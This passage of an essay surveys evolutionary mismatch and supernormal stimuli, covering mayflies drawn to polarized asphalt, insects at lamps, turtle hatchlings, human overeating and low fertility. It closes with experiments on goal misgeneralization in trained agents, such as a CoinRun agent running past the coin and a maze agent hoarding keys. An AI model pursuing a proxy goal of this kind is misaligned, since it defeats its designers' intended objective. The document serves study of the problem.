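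### Mayflies on a dry road

For *Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?* (1998), Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics spent two seasons watching six mayfly species beside a creek near Budapest, where an asphalt road ran one to five metres from the water. The females flew the same zigzag egg-laying flight over the road as over the creek, and each female's packet held 6,000 to 9,000 eggs. They preferred the smoothest and darkest patches of asphalt and turned back at the edges. Entomologists used to think that swarms gathered over the road because it was a landmark, or that a wet road attracted mayflies because it shone like water. But mayflies do not normally lay eggs on landmarks, and they also laid them on completely dry roads.

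The researchers laid sheets of different materials on the road and counted the mayflies landing on a 10-centimetre square of each. The table gives the total landings of one species in 24 half-minute counts on a single evening. Brightness is relative to the foil.

| Surface | Brightness | Degree of polarization | Landings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiny black plastic | 23% | 55% | 651 |
| Matt black cloth | 24% | 9% | 29 |
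| Shiny aluminium foil | 100% | 3% | 12 |
| Matt white cloth | 100% | 3% | 2 |

Darkness alone did not attract the mayflies, since the black cloth was as dark as the black plastic. Nor did shininess, since they ignored the foil. The sheets were all the same temperature, and smell is an unlikely cause because white plastic of the same material attracted almost no mayflies. When the researchers held the black plastic upright, so that the light it reflected no longer vibrated horizontally, no swarm formed beside it.

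When the researchers slowly moved the black plastic, the swarm of mayflies followed it. When they netted some mayflies over the plastic and released them on other surfaces, the mayflies flew back. But late in the evening, when the air had cooled and the mayflies were looking for somewhere to rest, they settled on all the sheets about equally. Their response to a surface depended on what they were doing at the time, just as the gulls' response to red eggs had varied between sitting on them and pecking at them.

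Kriska and colleagues suggested that asphalt could be a supernormal stimulus compared with a creek, because its polarization was more uniform. Ripples, shade and light returning from the bed made the creek's polarization patchy. Their explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly because no water surface was among the choices. At the viewing angle they used for the test surfaces, dry asphalt had a degree of polarization (d) of 31% and black plastic 55%, both within the natural range for water. The road also offered open sky, which mayflies need for mating, and warmth that prolonged their activity by about 15 minutes. The experiment shows that mayflies use horizontal polarization to find a place to lay eggs. Showing that they prefer stronger polarization than water produces required testing values above and below water's upper limit.

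### Five trays of oil

Robertson and colleagues did this in 2012 with water-breeding flies beside five tributaries of the Hudson River in New York State. They painted trays in five shades and filled them with salad oil, which gave each tray a smooth surface and caught any insect that landed.

| Tray | Degree of polarization | Comparable surfaces |
|---|---|---|
| White | 16% | Land and pale objects |
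| Light grey | 28% | Natural water |
| Medium grey | 51% | Natural water |
| Dark grey | 87% | Artificial surfaces |
| Black | 99% | Artificial surfaces |

The trays stood in rows parallel to the bank, 5, 10 and 50 metres from the river, with one tray of each shade in every row. The team trapped insects three times at each site, with each session lasting two hours and ending half an hour after sunset. They changed the order of the trays every 20 minutes so that no shade always had the best position.

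The trays caught 6,720 flies from 12 families, seven of which had enough individuals to analyse, from 2,790 non-biting midges down to 143 sand flies. In all seven, captures increased with polarization, and the trays with artificially strong polarization caught the most. For midges, captures rose more steeply at the top of the range. Distance from the river changed the strength of the preference for polarization in several families, but not in any consistent way.

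Biting midges and long-legged flies were partial exceptions. Ten metres from the river, they entered the 99% tray less often than the 87% tray. Evolved avoidance seems unlikely to explain this. Selection near cities should favour avoiding the strongest polarizers, but these sites were not very urban, and an evolved avoidance should have appeared at other distances too. Robertson and colleagues found no single explanation for the effects of distance.

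How supernormal the darker trays were depends on the range of polarization found in natural water. *Bioreplicated coatings for photovoltaic solar panels nearly eliminate light pollution* gives a range of 15% to 90%, which is wider than the one Robertson and colleagues give. By that measure, the 87% tray was near the top of the natural range and only the 99% tray exceeded it. The overall conclusion still holds, because captures from the seven families combined were highest at 99%, but it is weaker for the two families whose captures dipped at that level.

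The trays that polarized light more strongly were also darker, so this experiment alone cannot separate the effects of polarization and darkness. The black cloth experiment on the Hungarian road did separate them, but for mayflies rather than flies. Each row of trays also stood on a large black tarpaulin, which strongly polarized light and attracted insects to the area. The counts can therefore be used to compare the trays with one another, but not to estimate what share of the insects would have left the river for them.

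The response is supernormal because the flies preferred a stronger signal than water gives. Such surfaces are also traps, because eggs laid there die even though a river where they could hatch is nearby. Many adults also fail to leave the area and become exhausted or are eaten.

This fits Staddon's argument about one-sided errors. Land polarizes light less than water does, so insects that laid eggs on weakly polarizing surfaces lost them, but almost no deadly natural surface polarized light more than water. Kriska and colleagues mention natural tar pits as a rare exception. Pits such as those at Rancho La Brea in Los Angeles trapped water insects during the Pleistocene, probably because their dark surfaces polarized light so strongly. There were presumably too few pits to change the preferences of whole species.

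### White lines on solar panels

Solar panels are smooth and dark, and at the Brewster angle they polarize reflected light almost completely. In 2010 Gábor Horváth, Robertson and other colleagues tested how strongly the panels attract wild insects. Mayflies, stoneflies, long-legged flies and horseflies were among the most strongly attracted. Panels with white borders and white grid lines, which reflect mostly unpolarized light, attracted 10 to 26 times fewer insects.

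The grid works by breaking up a large area of apparent water into small ones. Fragmentation helps the insects here because the habitat is false, although conservationists usually try to prevent it. The white lines cover part of the panel and reduce its performance by about 1.8%, according to the environmental news site Enviweb. The experiment measured attraction but not breeding or predation, so it doesn't show how many more young the insects would produce if every panel had a grid. A later approach is to give panels a textured coating that reflects less light.

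These remedies remove the misleading cue but leave the insects' preference unchanged. They also confirm that the reflected light attracted the insects, because a small change in it eliminated most of the attraction to an otherwise identical object.

### Turtles heading inland

Sea turtles hatch under the sand and must crawl to the water, usually at night. On a natural beach, the horizon over the sea is low, open and comparatively bright, while dunes and vegetation form a higher, darker outline inland. Loggerhead hatchlings crawl towards short-wavelength light, such as violet and blue-green, and away from dark raised shapes. *Disorientation patterns of loggerhead sea turtle (Caretta caretta) hatchlings in Pinellas County* (McNally, Oakley and colleagues, 2026) reports that they also turn away from yellowish light, with wavelengths above about 560 nanometres.

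Brightness and the height of the horizon normally both guide turtle hatchlings towards the sea. Lamps behind the beach make the land brighter and the seaward horizon harder to pick out, so a hatchling that crawls towards the light may go inland. Extra time on the sand dries it out and exposes it to predators.

McNally and colleagues examined tracks from 1,048 loggerhead nests on a heavily developed stretch of Florida coast between 2018 and 2023. They counted a nest as disoriented if at least five hatchlings had strayed from the natural path to the sea. By that definition, 377 nests (36%) were disoriented, and the yearly rate ranged from 26% to 50%. At those nests, an average of 54% of the hatchlings that emerged went astray. Tracks showed that 39% of the disoriented hatchlings eventually reached the water, while 6% reached roads or car parks.

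The survey had no unlit beach for comparison, so lamps may not account for all 377 cases. But the pattern fits the lighting explanation. Disorientation was more common on nights with less moonlight, when lamps stand out more. It was less common among nests at the top of the beach than in the middle, perhaps because hatchlings directly below the dunes and walls could see fewer of the lamps.

Experiments that switch a light on and off give stronger evidence of cause. *Artificial light on water attracts turtle hatchlings during their near shore transit* reports one in which researchers released 40 tagged hatchlings at the water's edge over two nights, half in ambient light and half with a 400-watt lamp shining from a moored boat. On the second night they moved the lamp to the other side and reversed the order of the treatments, so neither the current nor the time of night could explain the results.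 The lamp attracted the hatchlings even after they had reached the sea. This is more surprising than its effect on land, because wave direction and the earth's magnetic field may also guide hatchlings once they are swimming.

Florida's guidelines recommend shielded lamps that point downwards and emit only light of 560 nanometres or longer. Amber lamps attract hatchlings less than white ones do but can still disorient them, so changing the colour alone is not enough. In the Florida survey, hatchlings were disoriented at five of the 23 nests with barriers against artificial light (22%), compared with 36% of the other nests. With so few barriers, that difference could easily be due to chance, and the barriers were not assigned at random.

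The effect on turtle populations is harder to establish. The review *Impacts of artificial light at night in marine ecosystems* explains that turtles live for decades before they breed, so a beach may lose many hatchlings long before the number of nesting females falls.

### Do moths want to reach the lamp?

Insects around a lamp look as if they are trying to reach it, and long-standing explanations assume that they are. One is that insects treat a bright spot as a gap in the foliage and fly to it to escape. Another is that the lamp's heat attracts them, but insects still gather around LED lamps, which give off very little heat.

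Another popular explanation is that insects steer by the moon. Because the moon is so far away, an insect that keeps it at a constant angle flies in a straight line. If the insect does the same with a nearby lamp, it has to keep turning and may spiral in. On this account, a lamp gives a moth a false direction, much as it does a hatchling turtle.

Fabian, Sondhi and colleagues (2024) tested these ideas in *Why flying insects gather at artificial light* by filming insects in three dimensions. They made 477 field recordings in Costa Rica of insects from ten orders, using infrared light so that filming would not add visible light. Insects near a lamp often circled it, climbed away until they stalled, or flipped upside down above it and dived to the ground. These movements were rare in the dark.

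The team then put tiny reflective markers on dragonflies and moths to track which way their backs faced as they flew in a tent two metres wide. All four main species flew mostly at right angles to the direction of the lamp rather than towards it, with their backs tilted towards it. On a scale where 1 means tilted exactly towards the lamp and −1 exactly away from it, common darter dragonflies averaged 0.84 with the lamp on and 0.17 in darkness.

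The proposed cause is the dorsal light response, a reflex that keeps an insect's back towards the brightest part of its surroundings. For as long as insects have flown, the brightest part has nearly always been the sky, even at night. A small insect in a fast turn cannot easily feel the direction of gravity, so the sky's brightness helps it tell which way is up.

Near a lamp, the same reflex changes the insect's course. An insect's wings push it mainly in the direction its back faces, so when the back tilts sideways, part of the push is sideways too. If it flies level at speed v with its back tilted by an angle β, it turns in a circle of radius

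r = v²/(g tan β),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. The darters' median tilt was about 12° under a bright ceiling and 44° near a lamp. At two metres per second, the first tilt gives a circle with a radius of 1.9 metres, and the second gives one of 0.42 metres. If the tilt is always towards the lamp, the insect keeps circling it without having aimed for it.

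### Moving the sky

If insects use light to tell which way is up, the position of the light should matter more than its presence. Fabian and colleagues shone an ultraviolet lamp onto a white sheet on the ground, and insects flying over it turned upside down and crashed. When they stretched the sheet overhead and lit it from below, like a patch of sky, insects flew beneath it normally. The median recorded flight path was 3.2 times as long as the straight line between its ends near a bare lamp, and 1.2 times as long under the glowing sheet.

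Small insects in a clear tank behaved the same way. With ultraviolet light above, they flew up steadily. With the light below, every kind except vinegar flies tipped over and crashed soon after take-off. Escape towards the light does not explain the crashes, because an insect trying to reach a light below it can fly down. White light from below did not destabilize the true flies in the tank, so the effect depends on wavelength as well as direction.

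Another test concerned the lunar compass. An insect using a lamp as a compass should keep the light on the same side of its body, so it should keep circling in the same direction when one lamp goes off and another comes on. The insect moved to the new lamp in 37 videos and reversed direction in 25 of them. Most of these videos showed butterflies, which fly by day, but the result was similar for night-flying owlet moths, which reversed in 9 of 12 videos.

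Fabian and colleagues simulated insects that tend to tilt their backs towards the light, and found that this reflex was enough to produce the observed paths. The same settings produced circling, stalling or inversion depending on where the insect started. With randomly varied settings, most simulated insects stayed near the lamp, but without the tilt they moved away at a median of 1.85 metres per second. The simulation tested only whether tilting could be sufficient, so it doesn't rule out other mechanisms.

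Some insects also did not fit the pattern. Vinegar flies and three captive oleander hawkmoths were unaffected, although lamps in the field do catch oleander hawkmoths. Fabian and colleagues also do not know why insects do not tilt towards the moon when it is low. They suggest that insects may switch off the reflex in some circumstances. That could be true, but until someone finds out which circumstances, we cannot use the explanation to predict which insects a lamp will catch.

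### Longer flights and direct ones

The recordings covered only the last metre or two before a lamp. To follow moths over longer distances, Degen and colleagues (2024, data set for *Shedding light with harmonic radar*) released males in the centre of a circle of six streetlights, each 85 metres away, and tracked them by radar. Only 4% flew to a light. Hawkmoths and lappet moths flew more winding paths with the lights on, even outside the lit area. The streetlights also acted as a barrier to lappet moths when the moon was not available as a cue.

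The radar study tracked 95 moths up to a kilometre from the release point, according to the University of Würzburg's *Light Pollution Disturbs Moths Even in the Dark* (2024). Its results suggest that lamps mostly catch insects that happen to pass close by. But the moths' paths also changed where the lamps did not light the ground, which back-tilting near a lamp may not explain. Degen says her team does not yet understand how the moon and the lamps interact.

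Other work suggests that some moths do fly towards a lamp. In indoor tests of one species, reported in *Phototaxis Characteristics of Lymantria xylina*, a third of the males flew directly to the lamp, but only 0.6% of females that were not laying eggs did. Males also fly more, which may account for part of this difference, but a reflex for staying upright does not readily explain it, because the reflex should work in both sexes. In *Pulsed artificial light at night alters moth flight behaviour*, Fabusova, Gaston and Troscianko (2024) exposed 428 wild moths of 64 species to brief flashes like those of passing headlights. A cool white LED flash increased both erratic flight and flight towards the light, so one lamp may have more than one effect.

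Gollo (2026), in *Why are insects attracted to light?*, proposes that flying towards light is an adaptation for finding mates. In his simulations, insects that headed for a light were more likely to meet scent trails left by potential mates, and under some conditions light-seeking took over the population in more than 90% of runs. This would help explain why males respond to light more strongly than females. However, the simulations show only that light-seeking could have been useful under their assumptions, and they don't account for the insects that circled a lamp or crashed beside it. The flight recordings are much better evidence at close range, but the question is still open over longer distances.

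Distant night lighting can also give a flying insect a false heading. *Skyglow-Induced Luminance Gradients Influence Orientation in a Migratory Moth* reports that fall armyworm moths turned from their normal seasonal direction towards the darker part of the sky when distant lights made one side brighter. They held this heading steadily, both indoors and under real skyglow.

Hiding the lamp from view may be the most effective way to make road lighting attract fewer insects. In a field test reported in *Reducing the fatal attraction of nocturnal insects*, shielded lights that shone only where people needed them attracted hardly more insects than unlit lamps did. Dimming ordinary lights to a fifth of their brightness did not significantly change the number of insects they attracted. The result fits the reflex explanation, because a shielded lamp is less likely to be the brightest thing an insect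 sees, but most other explanations also predict fewer insects at a lamp they cannot see. Moths in lit areas may also be evolving a weaker attraction to light.

### Target, heading and steering

Dead insects on black plastic look much like dead insects under a lamp, and counting them would not distinguish the two cases. Their behaviour before death is more informative. A mayfly over black plastic competently reaches the wrong target. It flies under full control, returns if someone carries it away, and completes the egg-laying it came for.

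A hatchling turtle also moves well, but a street lamp can draw it in the wrong direction because it uses brightness as a guide to the sea. Unlike a mayfly, which can lay its eggs on plastic, the turtle can't complete its journey at the lamp. If the lamp goes off, the turtle can still reach the water using the same crawling behaviour.

On Fabian's account, an insect circles a lamp because the light upsets its sense of which way is up, which it needs for flying anywhere, and not because it has a mistaken destination. "Trap" may therefore be the wrong word, because the strict definition requires an animal to prefer the worse option, and an insect that cannot steer away has not shown a preference. Distinctions like these determine whether such cases count as failures of goals or of capabilities.

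One animal can make more than one of these errors in an evening. Some mayflies follow rivers by the polarized light reflected from the water. Where a lit road bridge interrupts that light, they swarm around the lamps in huge numbers, and the females then lay their eggs on the asphalt.

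## Evolutionary mismatch in humans

Some people of African descent carry variants of a gene called *APOL1* that protect them against trypanosomes, the parasites that cause sleeping sickness. Selection made these variants common in Africa. In the United States, which has no sleeping sickness, they raise African Americans' risk of kidney disease. *Applying an evolutionary mismatch framework to understand disease susceptibility* (Lea, Clark and colleagues, 2023) describes this as one of only a handful of clear genetic cases of mismatch in humans.

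Claims of human mismatch are far more common than clear cases. Writers have used the idea to explain obesity, depression, short-sightedness and falling birth rates. These claims are hard to test because nobody can raise people in an ancestral environment for comparison.

### What a mismatch claim has to contain

A complete claim of mismatch includes the trait, the past and present environments, an explanation of how the difference between those environments makes the trait harmful, and a measurement of the harm. The table compares the mayflies' case with two common claims about people.

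| Part of the claim | Mayflies on asphalt | Overeating | Small families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait | Attraction to horizontally polarized light | Liking for sweet and fatty food | Desire for sex |
| Past environment | Such light came from water | Rich food was scarce | Sex often led to pregnancy |
| Present environment | Roads reflect it too | Rich food is cheap | Contraception is reliable |
| Causal link | Females lay eggs on roads | People eat more than they use | People have sex without conceiving |
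| Cost | The eggs die | Weight gain and disease | Fewer descendants |

Lloyd and colleagues add that a claim of mismatch must specify the population, because people have evolved differently in different places. Many adults cannot digest milk sugar, but the ability to digest it in adulthood evolved at least twice, in Europe and in Africa, through different genetic changes. A diet rich in milk may therefore be a mismatch for only some people.

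The mismatched trait can be hard to identify. Atherosclerosis, the build-up of fatty deposits in the arteries, may hardly have existed in the past. Lloyd and colleagues treat it as a result of older traits meeting modern conditions rather than as a trait itself, so anyone claiming a mismatch has to specify which traits and which conditions are involved.

Lea and colleagues set three tests for a mismatch disease. It must be more common or severe in the new environment, researchers must tie it to a particular difference between the environments, and they must find the biological mechanism. There is good evidence that heart disease meets the first two. It is rare among people who live by hunting, gathering, herding or small-scale farming, and they get five to ten times as much daily physical activity as adults in industrial countries. Equally active people in industrial countries have similarly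 low rates. There is much less genetic evidence for the third test.

### Fitness, health and happiness

Heart disease usually kills people after they have had their children, so it may cause great suffering while hardly affecting fitness. Lloyd and colleagues count such harm as mismatch. Bourrat and Griffiths reply in *The Idea of Mismatch in Evolutionary Medicine* that researchers in that field consistently define mismatch in terms of fitness, even if they sometimes mention wellbeing when writing for the public.

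Reproductive fitness and health can also conflict. Bourrat and Griffiths point out that the balance of nutrients that gives the longest life differs from the one that gives the most offspring. Contraception is a more familiar example. A couple with one planned child may be healthier and happier than a great-grandmother who had eight, but they will probably leave fewer descendants.

### The sweetness-and-fat hypothesis

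The usual evolutionary explanation of obesity is that people evolved to like sweet and fatty foods when such foods were hard to get. Both tastes were good signs of calories, and fat has more than twice as many per gram as sugar. According to *Eating Disorders*, ancestral humans spent more energy on average getting food, so it made sense to take full advantage of any they found. Now that rich food is cheap and easy to get, the same appetite leads people to eat too much.

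*Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain* (Hall, Ayuketah et al., 2019) reports the best-known experiment on modern food and overeating. Ultra-processed foods are industrial products made mostly from cheap extracted ingredients and additives, with little whole food. Twenty adults lived in a hospital research ward for four weeks, spending two weeks on an ultra-processed diet and two on an unprocessed one, in random order. The researchers offered them about twice the calories they needed and told them to eat as much or as little as they liked. They closely matched the meals on the two diets for calories, sugar, fat, fibre and salt.

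People ate 508 more kilocalories a day on the ultra-processed diet. About 280 of these came from carbohydrate and 230 from fat, and protein intake was almost unchanged. They gained an average of 0.9 kg in two weeks on this diet and lost 0.9 kg on the other. Some of the difference was probably water, since they also ate more salt on the ultra-processed diet.

These results fit the simplest version of the sweetness-and-fat hypothesis poorly. People rated the two diets about equally pleasant, and they ate slightly less sugar on the ultra-processed diet (93 grams a day, versus 97). Something other than sweeter or tastier food seems to have made them eat more.

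One candidate is protein leverage, the hypothesis that people keep eating until they have had a roughly fixed amount of protein. Someone who always eats 70 grams of protein (280 kcal) will eat 2,000 kcal in total if protein supplies 14% of the calories in their food, and 2,240 kcal if it supplies 12.5%. According to Bourrat and Griffiths, such a rule could have evolved because the body cannot easily store protein, and it seldom led to overeating because foods rich in fat and carbohydrate but low in protein used to be rare. In Hall's trial, protein supplied 14% of the calories on offer in the ultra-processed diet and 15.6% in the other. Hall and colleagues calculated that this difference could account for at most about half of the extra eating. They also wondered why people who wanted protein did not choose the foods that had more of it.

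People also ate the ultra-processed meals faster, perhaps because the food was softer. The solid food in those meals had about 85% more calories per gram. The researchers had matched overall calories per gram by dissolving fibre in the drinks, but drinks do little to make people feel full. *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets* reports a later trial that compared two diets, both about 95% ultra-processed, that people ate at different speeds. Eating speed affected calorie intake throughout the two weeks on each diet, even though the degree of processing was the same.

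Brunstrom, Schatzker and colleagues (2025), in *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*, used Hall's data to examine why people took in fewer calories on the unprocessed diet. Not counting snacks and drinks, people ate 57% more food by weight on that diet but about 330 fewer kcal a day, because they chose a lot of fruit and vegetables. The researchers suggest that people seek vitamins and minerals as well as calories, but they developed this idea after the trial, from the choices of the same 20 people.

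### Later trials

*Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence* summarizes a Japanese trial in which nine overweight men ate 813.5 kcal more a day on an ultra-processed diet than on an unprocessed one. Each diet lasted only a week, and the two differed considerably in fibre.

A longer trial in England gave a less dramatic result. In *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines*, 55 adults received two diets for eight weeks each, both based on official British healthy-eating advice. They lost 2.06% of their weight on the minimally processed diet and 1.05% on the ultra-processed one. Processing may therefore matter even when the diet is otherwise fairly healthy, but ultra-processed food does not always make people gain weight.

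Rutigliani, Balagtas and Mattes (2026), in *A Critical Review of the Science on "Highly" Processed Food Intake*, are sceptical of all these trials. They note that in the English trial the difference between the diets appeared only in the first eight-week period and that participants found the minimally processed food less appealing. In another trial, 43 men ate about the same number of calories on both diets.

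They also argue that the effect Hall found was temporary. Intake on the ultra-processed diet fell by about 25 kcal each day, and they extrapolate that the difference between the diets would have vanished within another two weeks. This seems too quick, because intake on the unprocessed diet was also drifting down. The difference averaged 508 kcal a day over both weeks and was still 459 in the second, so it must have been about 557 in the first. At that rate of decline, the difference would have taken about four more weeks to disappear, and two weeks of data can't show whether the decline would have continued.

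Their other evidence counts more strongly against the idea that processing explains obesity. Between 1980 and 2016, the share of Americans with obesity rose from about 12% to almost 35%, while the share of highly processed food in the diet stayed within a few per cent of its 1988 level. If these figures are right, some other change in food or daily life must have contributed.

### From overeating to its evolutionary cause

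Even a perfect feeding trial would provide only part of the evidence for an evolutionary mismatch. Hall and colleagues changed what people ate and measured the effects, so their trial is good evidence that the food caused the overeating. But both diets were modern, and the trial did not test whether the participants' appetites were inherited or had ever improved fitness.

The trial fits several evolutionary explanations about equally well. People may have evolved to prize rich food, to eat until they had enough protein, or to look for vitamins. It also fits an explanation in which selection never favoured the behaviour. If fullness takes some time to register, anyone eating soft, dense food quickly will take in extra calories before stopping. *Even when calories and nutrients match* (Dolan, 2026) reports that an ultra-processed meal raised insulin more than a closely matched whole-food meal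 did. This is evidence of how the body handles such food, but not of how that response evolved.

For evidence about the past, Lloyd and colleagues suggest comparing peoples with different traditional diets, and related animals, such as rodents that eat grain and rodents that do not. For instance, if the protein rule evolved because low-protein food was rare, it should be weaker in species that have long lived on such food.

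### Contraception and small families

In the early 1960s, women worldwide had about five children each. The United Nations put the figure for 2024 at about 2.25, and in more than half of all countries it was below 2.1, roughly what a population needs to replace itself. South Korea's rate fell to 0.72 in 2023. Many people in countries with low fertility could feed and raise more children than they have.

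According to the mismatch explanation, people evolved to want things that used to lead to children. Sex fairly often led to pregnancy, and attachment to the baby then helped keep it alive, so a separate desire for many descendants would have added little. Contraception lets people satisfy the desire for sex without having a child. It is a favourite example among AI researchers who compare evolution with training.

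Contraceptive technology cannot fully explain falling birth rates. French birth rates were already falling in the early nineteenth century, long before the pill. People also use contraception to have the number of children they want, and many want about two. That preference also needs explaining, and may come from a desire to give each child a good start or to do well oneself. Both desires could have increased fitness in societies where wealth and status helped people bring up more surviving children.

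Having fewer children could still increase fitness in the long run, because parents can invest more in each child and might eventually have more grandchildren and great-grandchildren. Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson tested this in 2012 with records of 14,000 Swedes born between 1915 and 1929 and their descendants. People from smaller families did better socially and economically, and the advantage lasted for generations, but they did not have more children, so small families brought no long-term gain in fitness in this population.

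The size of the fitness loss depends on what modern families are compared with. In many earlier populations nearly half of all children died before adulthood, and the human population grew very slowly for most of our history, so the average couple must have had only slightly more than two children who survived to have their own. A couple with two children today does about as well. Their fitness is low compared with what they could achieve, but not compared with their ancestors' fitness. Having two children therefore fits the definition of a trap, which depends on whether a better option is available, more easily than a definition of mismatch that compares the present with the past.

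Low average fertility is also weak evidence about selection, which depends on differences in how many children people have. In the Price equation, a low average makes w̄ small, while selection is the covariance between fitness and a trait. In 2010, Sean Byars, Stephen Stearns and colleagues measured such differences among women in the Framingham Heart Study, which has followed families in a Massachusetts town since 1948. They predicted that the women's descendants would have their first child slightly earlier and reach menopause slightly later. In 2017, Augustine Kong and colleagues found that Icelanders with more of the genetic variants associated with long schooling had fewer children, and that these variants had become very slightly rarer over the twentieth century. These studies show that selection continues in populations that use contraception, but neither measured whether it is strengthening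 the desire for children.

### How well do we know the past?

Critics object that there was no single ancestral environment. Some genes that affect appetite are so old that people share them with nematode worms, while some populations have adapted to milk within the last few thousand years. Anyone who claims that people evolved to eat one way has to specify the period. Groups that still live by hunting or small-scale farming are only a rough guide to ancestral conditions, as Lea and colleagues acknowledge, because they have histories of their own.

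Bourrat and Griffiths treat the past environment in a mismatch claim as a weighted average of the conditions in which selection acted on the trait, so it need not be a particular time or place. This makes sense in theory, but researchers still have to estimate the average, which is easiest when a condition stayed much the same until recently. For example, nearly all our ancestors had gut worms, but people in rich countries now rarely do. Lea and colleagues report that researchers have linked the loss of such parasites and microbes to the rise in inflammatory and autoimmune disease.

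Critics also call mismatch claims "just-so stories", plausible tales that nobody can check. Lloyd and colleagues reply that a just-so story is an untested hypothesis, and that every hypothesis starts out that way. They use the Dutch famine of the Second World War to show how a mismatch hypothesis can guide research. People who were in the womb during the seven-month famine later had more diet-related disease. Hunger might have disrupted their development, or their bodies might have prepared, in the normal way, for a lifetime of scarcity that never came. The two explanations lead to different predictions, so researchers can test them against each other.

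Bourrat and Griffiths argue that a disease can result from a poor fit between body and surroundings even when nothing about the modern world caused it, a possibility Lloyd and colleagues overlook. Even the best rule for predicting adult conditions from conditions in the womb will sometimes be wrong, so some people will develop the wrong metabolism even if the environment hasn't changed. This seems to me the most serious problem for mismatch claims about disease, because we can't tell from the number of cases today how many would have occurred anyway.

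Some mismatch claims are hard to refute. *Evolutionary Mismatch in Mating* suggests that choosing a partner without family involvement could make couples less satisfied, because relatives' involvement may help, or more satisfied, because they compromise less. A survey could provide evidence against either suggestion, but any result would be compatible with mismatch in general.

The philosopher Cofnas proposed the definition of mismatch that leaves out harm. By that definition, a mouse in a house without cats is mismatched, because it never uses its ability to escape them. Bourrat and Griffiths object that such a mouse copes well, and that the definition would also count an animal thriving on an ideal new food as mismatched. They are right that the definition is of little use in explaining disease. For contraception, though, it has the advantage of letting us say that sex no longer has its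 old effect without first deciding whether anyone is worse off.

### Approach, avoid or ignore

Ignoring something can be a mistake too, though most stories about human mismatch concern things that people pursue too eagerly. Earlier models had applied signal detection theory to choices such as running or foraging. Pollack and colleagues extended it to animals that can approach something new, avoid it or ignore it.

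Suppose an animal finds an unfamiliar object. Approaching it takes 1 unit of effort, and the animal gains 10 units if the object is food or loses 40 if it is dangerous. Avoiding the object takes 2 units and removes the risk. If the animal ignores the object, it loses 20 units if the object is dangerous and nothing otherwise.

| Chance of food | Chance of danger | Approach | Avoid | Ignore | Best choice |
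|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | −2.5 | −2 | −1 | Ignore |
| 5% | 15% | −6.5 | −2 | −3 | Avoid |
| 50% | 5% | +2 | −2 | −1 | Approach |

With only the first two options, the animal in the top row would have fled from something that probably did not matter. The third option also separates bad mistakes from worse ones. If the object is dangerous, the animal loses 20 units by ignoring it and 41 by approaching it. Pollack and colleagues use the framework to predict which animals will make mistakes in new conditions and to distinguish moderate traps from severe ones.

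In this example, the mistake an animal is likely to make depends on what its ancestors encountered. If unfamiliar things were usually food, it will tend to approach new dangers. If they were often dangerous, it will tend to avoid beneficial new food. If they seldom mattered either way, it will overlook both. The same reasoning could apply to people, who may crave sugar but give little thought to an exposed electrical socket.

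### Supernormal stimuli in human culture

Barrett, an evolutionary psychologist at Harvard, argues in her 2009 book *Supernormal Stimuli* that people are unusual because they make supernormal stimuli for themselves. Her examples include sugary drinks, pornography, television, toys with huge eyes and speeches about menacing enemies. She believes that such stimuli help drive obesity and war.

The idea is easy to apply but much harder to test, because calling a stimulus supernormal requires a natural one to compare it with. Toys with huge eyes are a promising case, because an experimenter can show people pictures of babies with eyes of different sizes and see which they prefer. The natural counterpart of a war speech is much less clear. Time spent watching television may not show that people prefer it to the company of friends, because television is also cheap and always available.

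Whether ultra-processed food acts as a supernormal stimulus depends on which response is measured. In Hall's trial, people got more calories from the ultra-processed meals, ate a greater weight of the unprocessed ones and found both about equally pleasant. Only the higher calorie intake looks like a supernormal response.

Some of Barrett's animal examples have the same problem. A hen that keeps laying because a farmer takes her eggs is not responding to an exaggerated egg, and a fighting fish that attacks a mirror sees a rival of ordinary size and colour. Barrett also describes instincts that developed for life on the savannah 10,000 years ago, but by then people lived in forests, deserts and cold northern plains, on every continent except Antarctica.

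Barrett recommends self-control, which she thinks the large human brain makes possible. Lloyd and colleagues are less hopeful about this because many people have already tried willpower and failed. They expect changing the available choices to work better. The white lines on solar panels did this for insects, and people can do something similar by keeping certain foods out of the house.

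## Goal misgeneralization in trained agents

Researchers who train artificial agents, unlike those who study human mismatch, build the original environment themselves and can repeat the training with one detail changed. In 2022 Langosco and colleagues did this with three adapted small video games, in the first experiments to demonstrate goal misgeneralization in reinforcement learning. Several later studies use the same games or simplified copies.

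### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It sees only the screen's pixels. Reaching the coin earns 10 points, the only reward in the game, and ends the level. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, so memorizing a route was of little use. In every level, the coin lay beside a wall at the right end.

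In tests with the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. This behaviour fits at least two goals, moving right and reaching the wall. To tell which the agent was pursuing, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept going right. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) builds a general method on tests like this. Observers change an agent's environment and infer what it intends from whether its behaviour adapts. The method works only if they can make enough changes to rule out other possible intentions.

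The wall test also showed that two parts of the agent had learned different things. The "actor", which chooses the moves, had learned to move right. The "critic", which estimates how much reward is still to come and so guides the actor's training, had learned to associate the wall with reward. Its estimates were highest when the agent stood beside the wall, before passing through it, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them.

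Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in a small share of levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced how often the agents missed the coin, and larger shares reduced it further.

### Cheese, gems and keys

In the second game, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. During training the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers moved it, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained other agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. These agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, even though a small region already made the corner an imperfect guide to the cheese.

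In another version of the maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line that could be anywhere, so location was not a clue. It was then tested with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Its training had not determined whether colour or shape mattered, so choosing the gem is a mistake only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines.

In the third game, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests. With ten keys and five chests, for example, five keys are useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the level trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displays in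 a corner of the screen.

### When a system can learn the wrong goal

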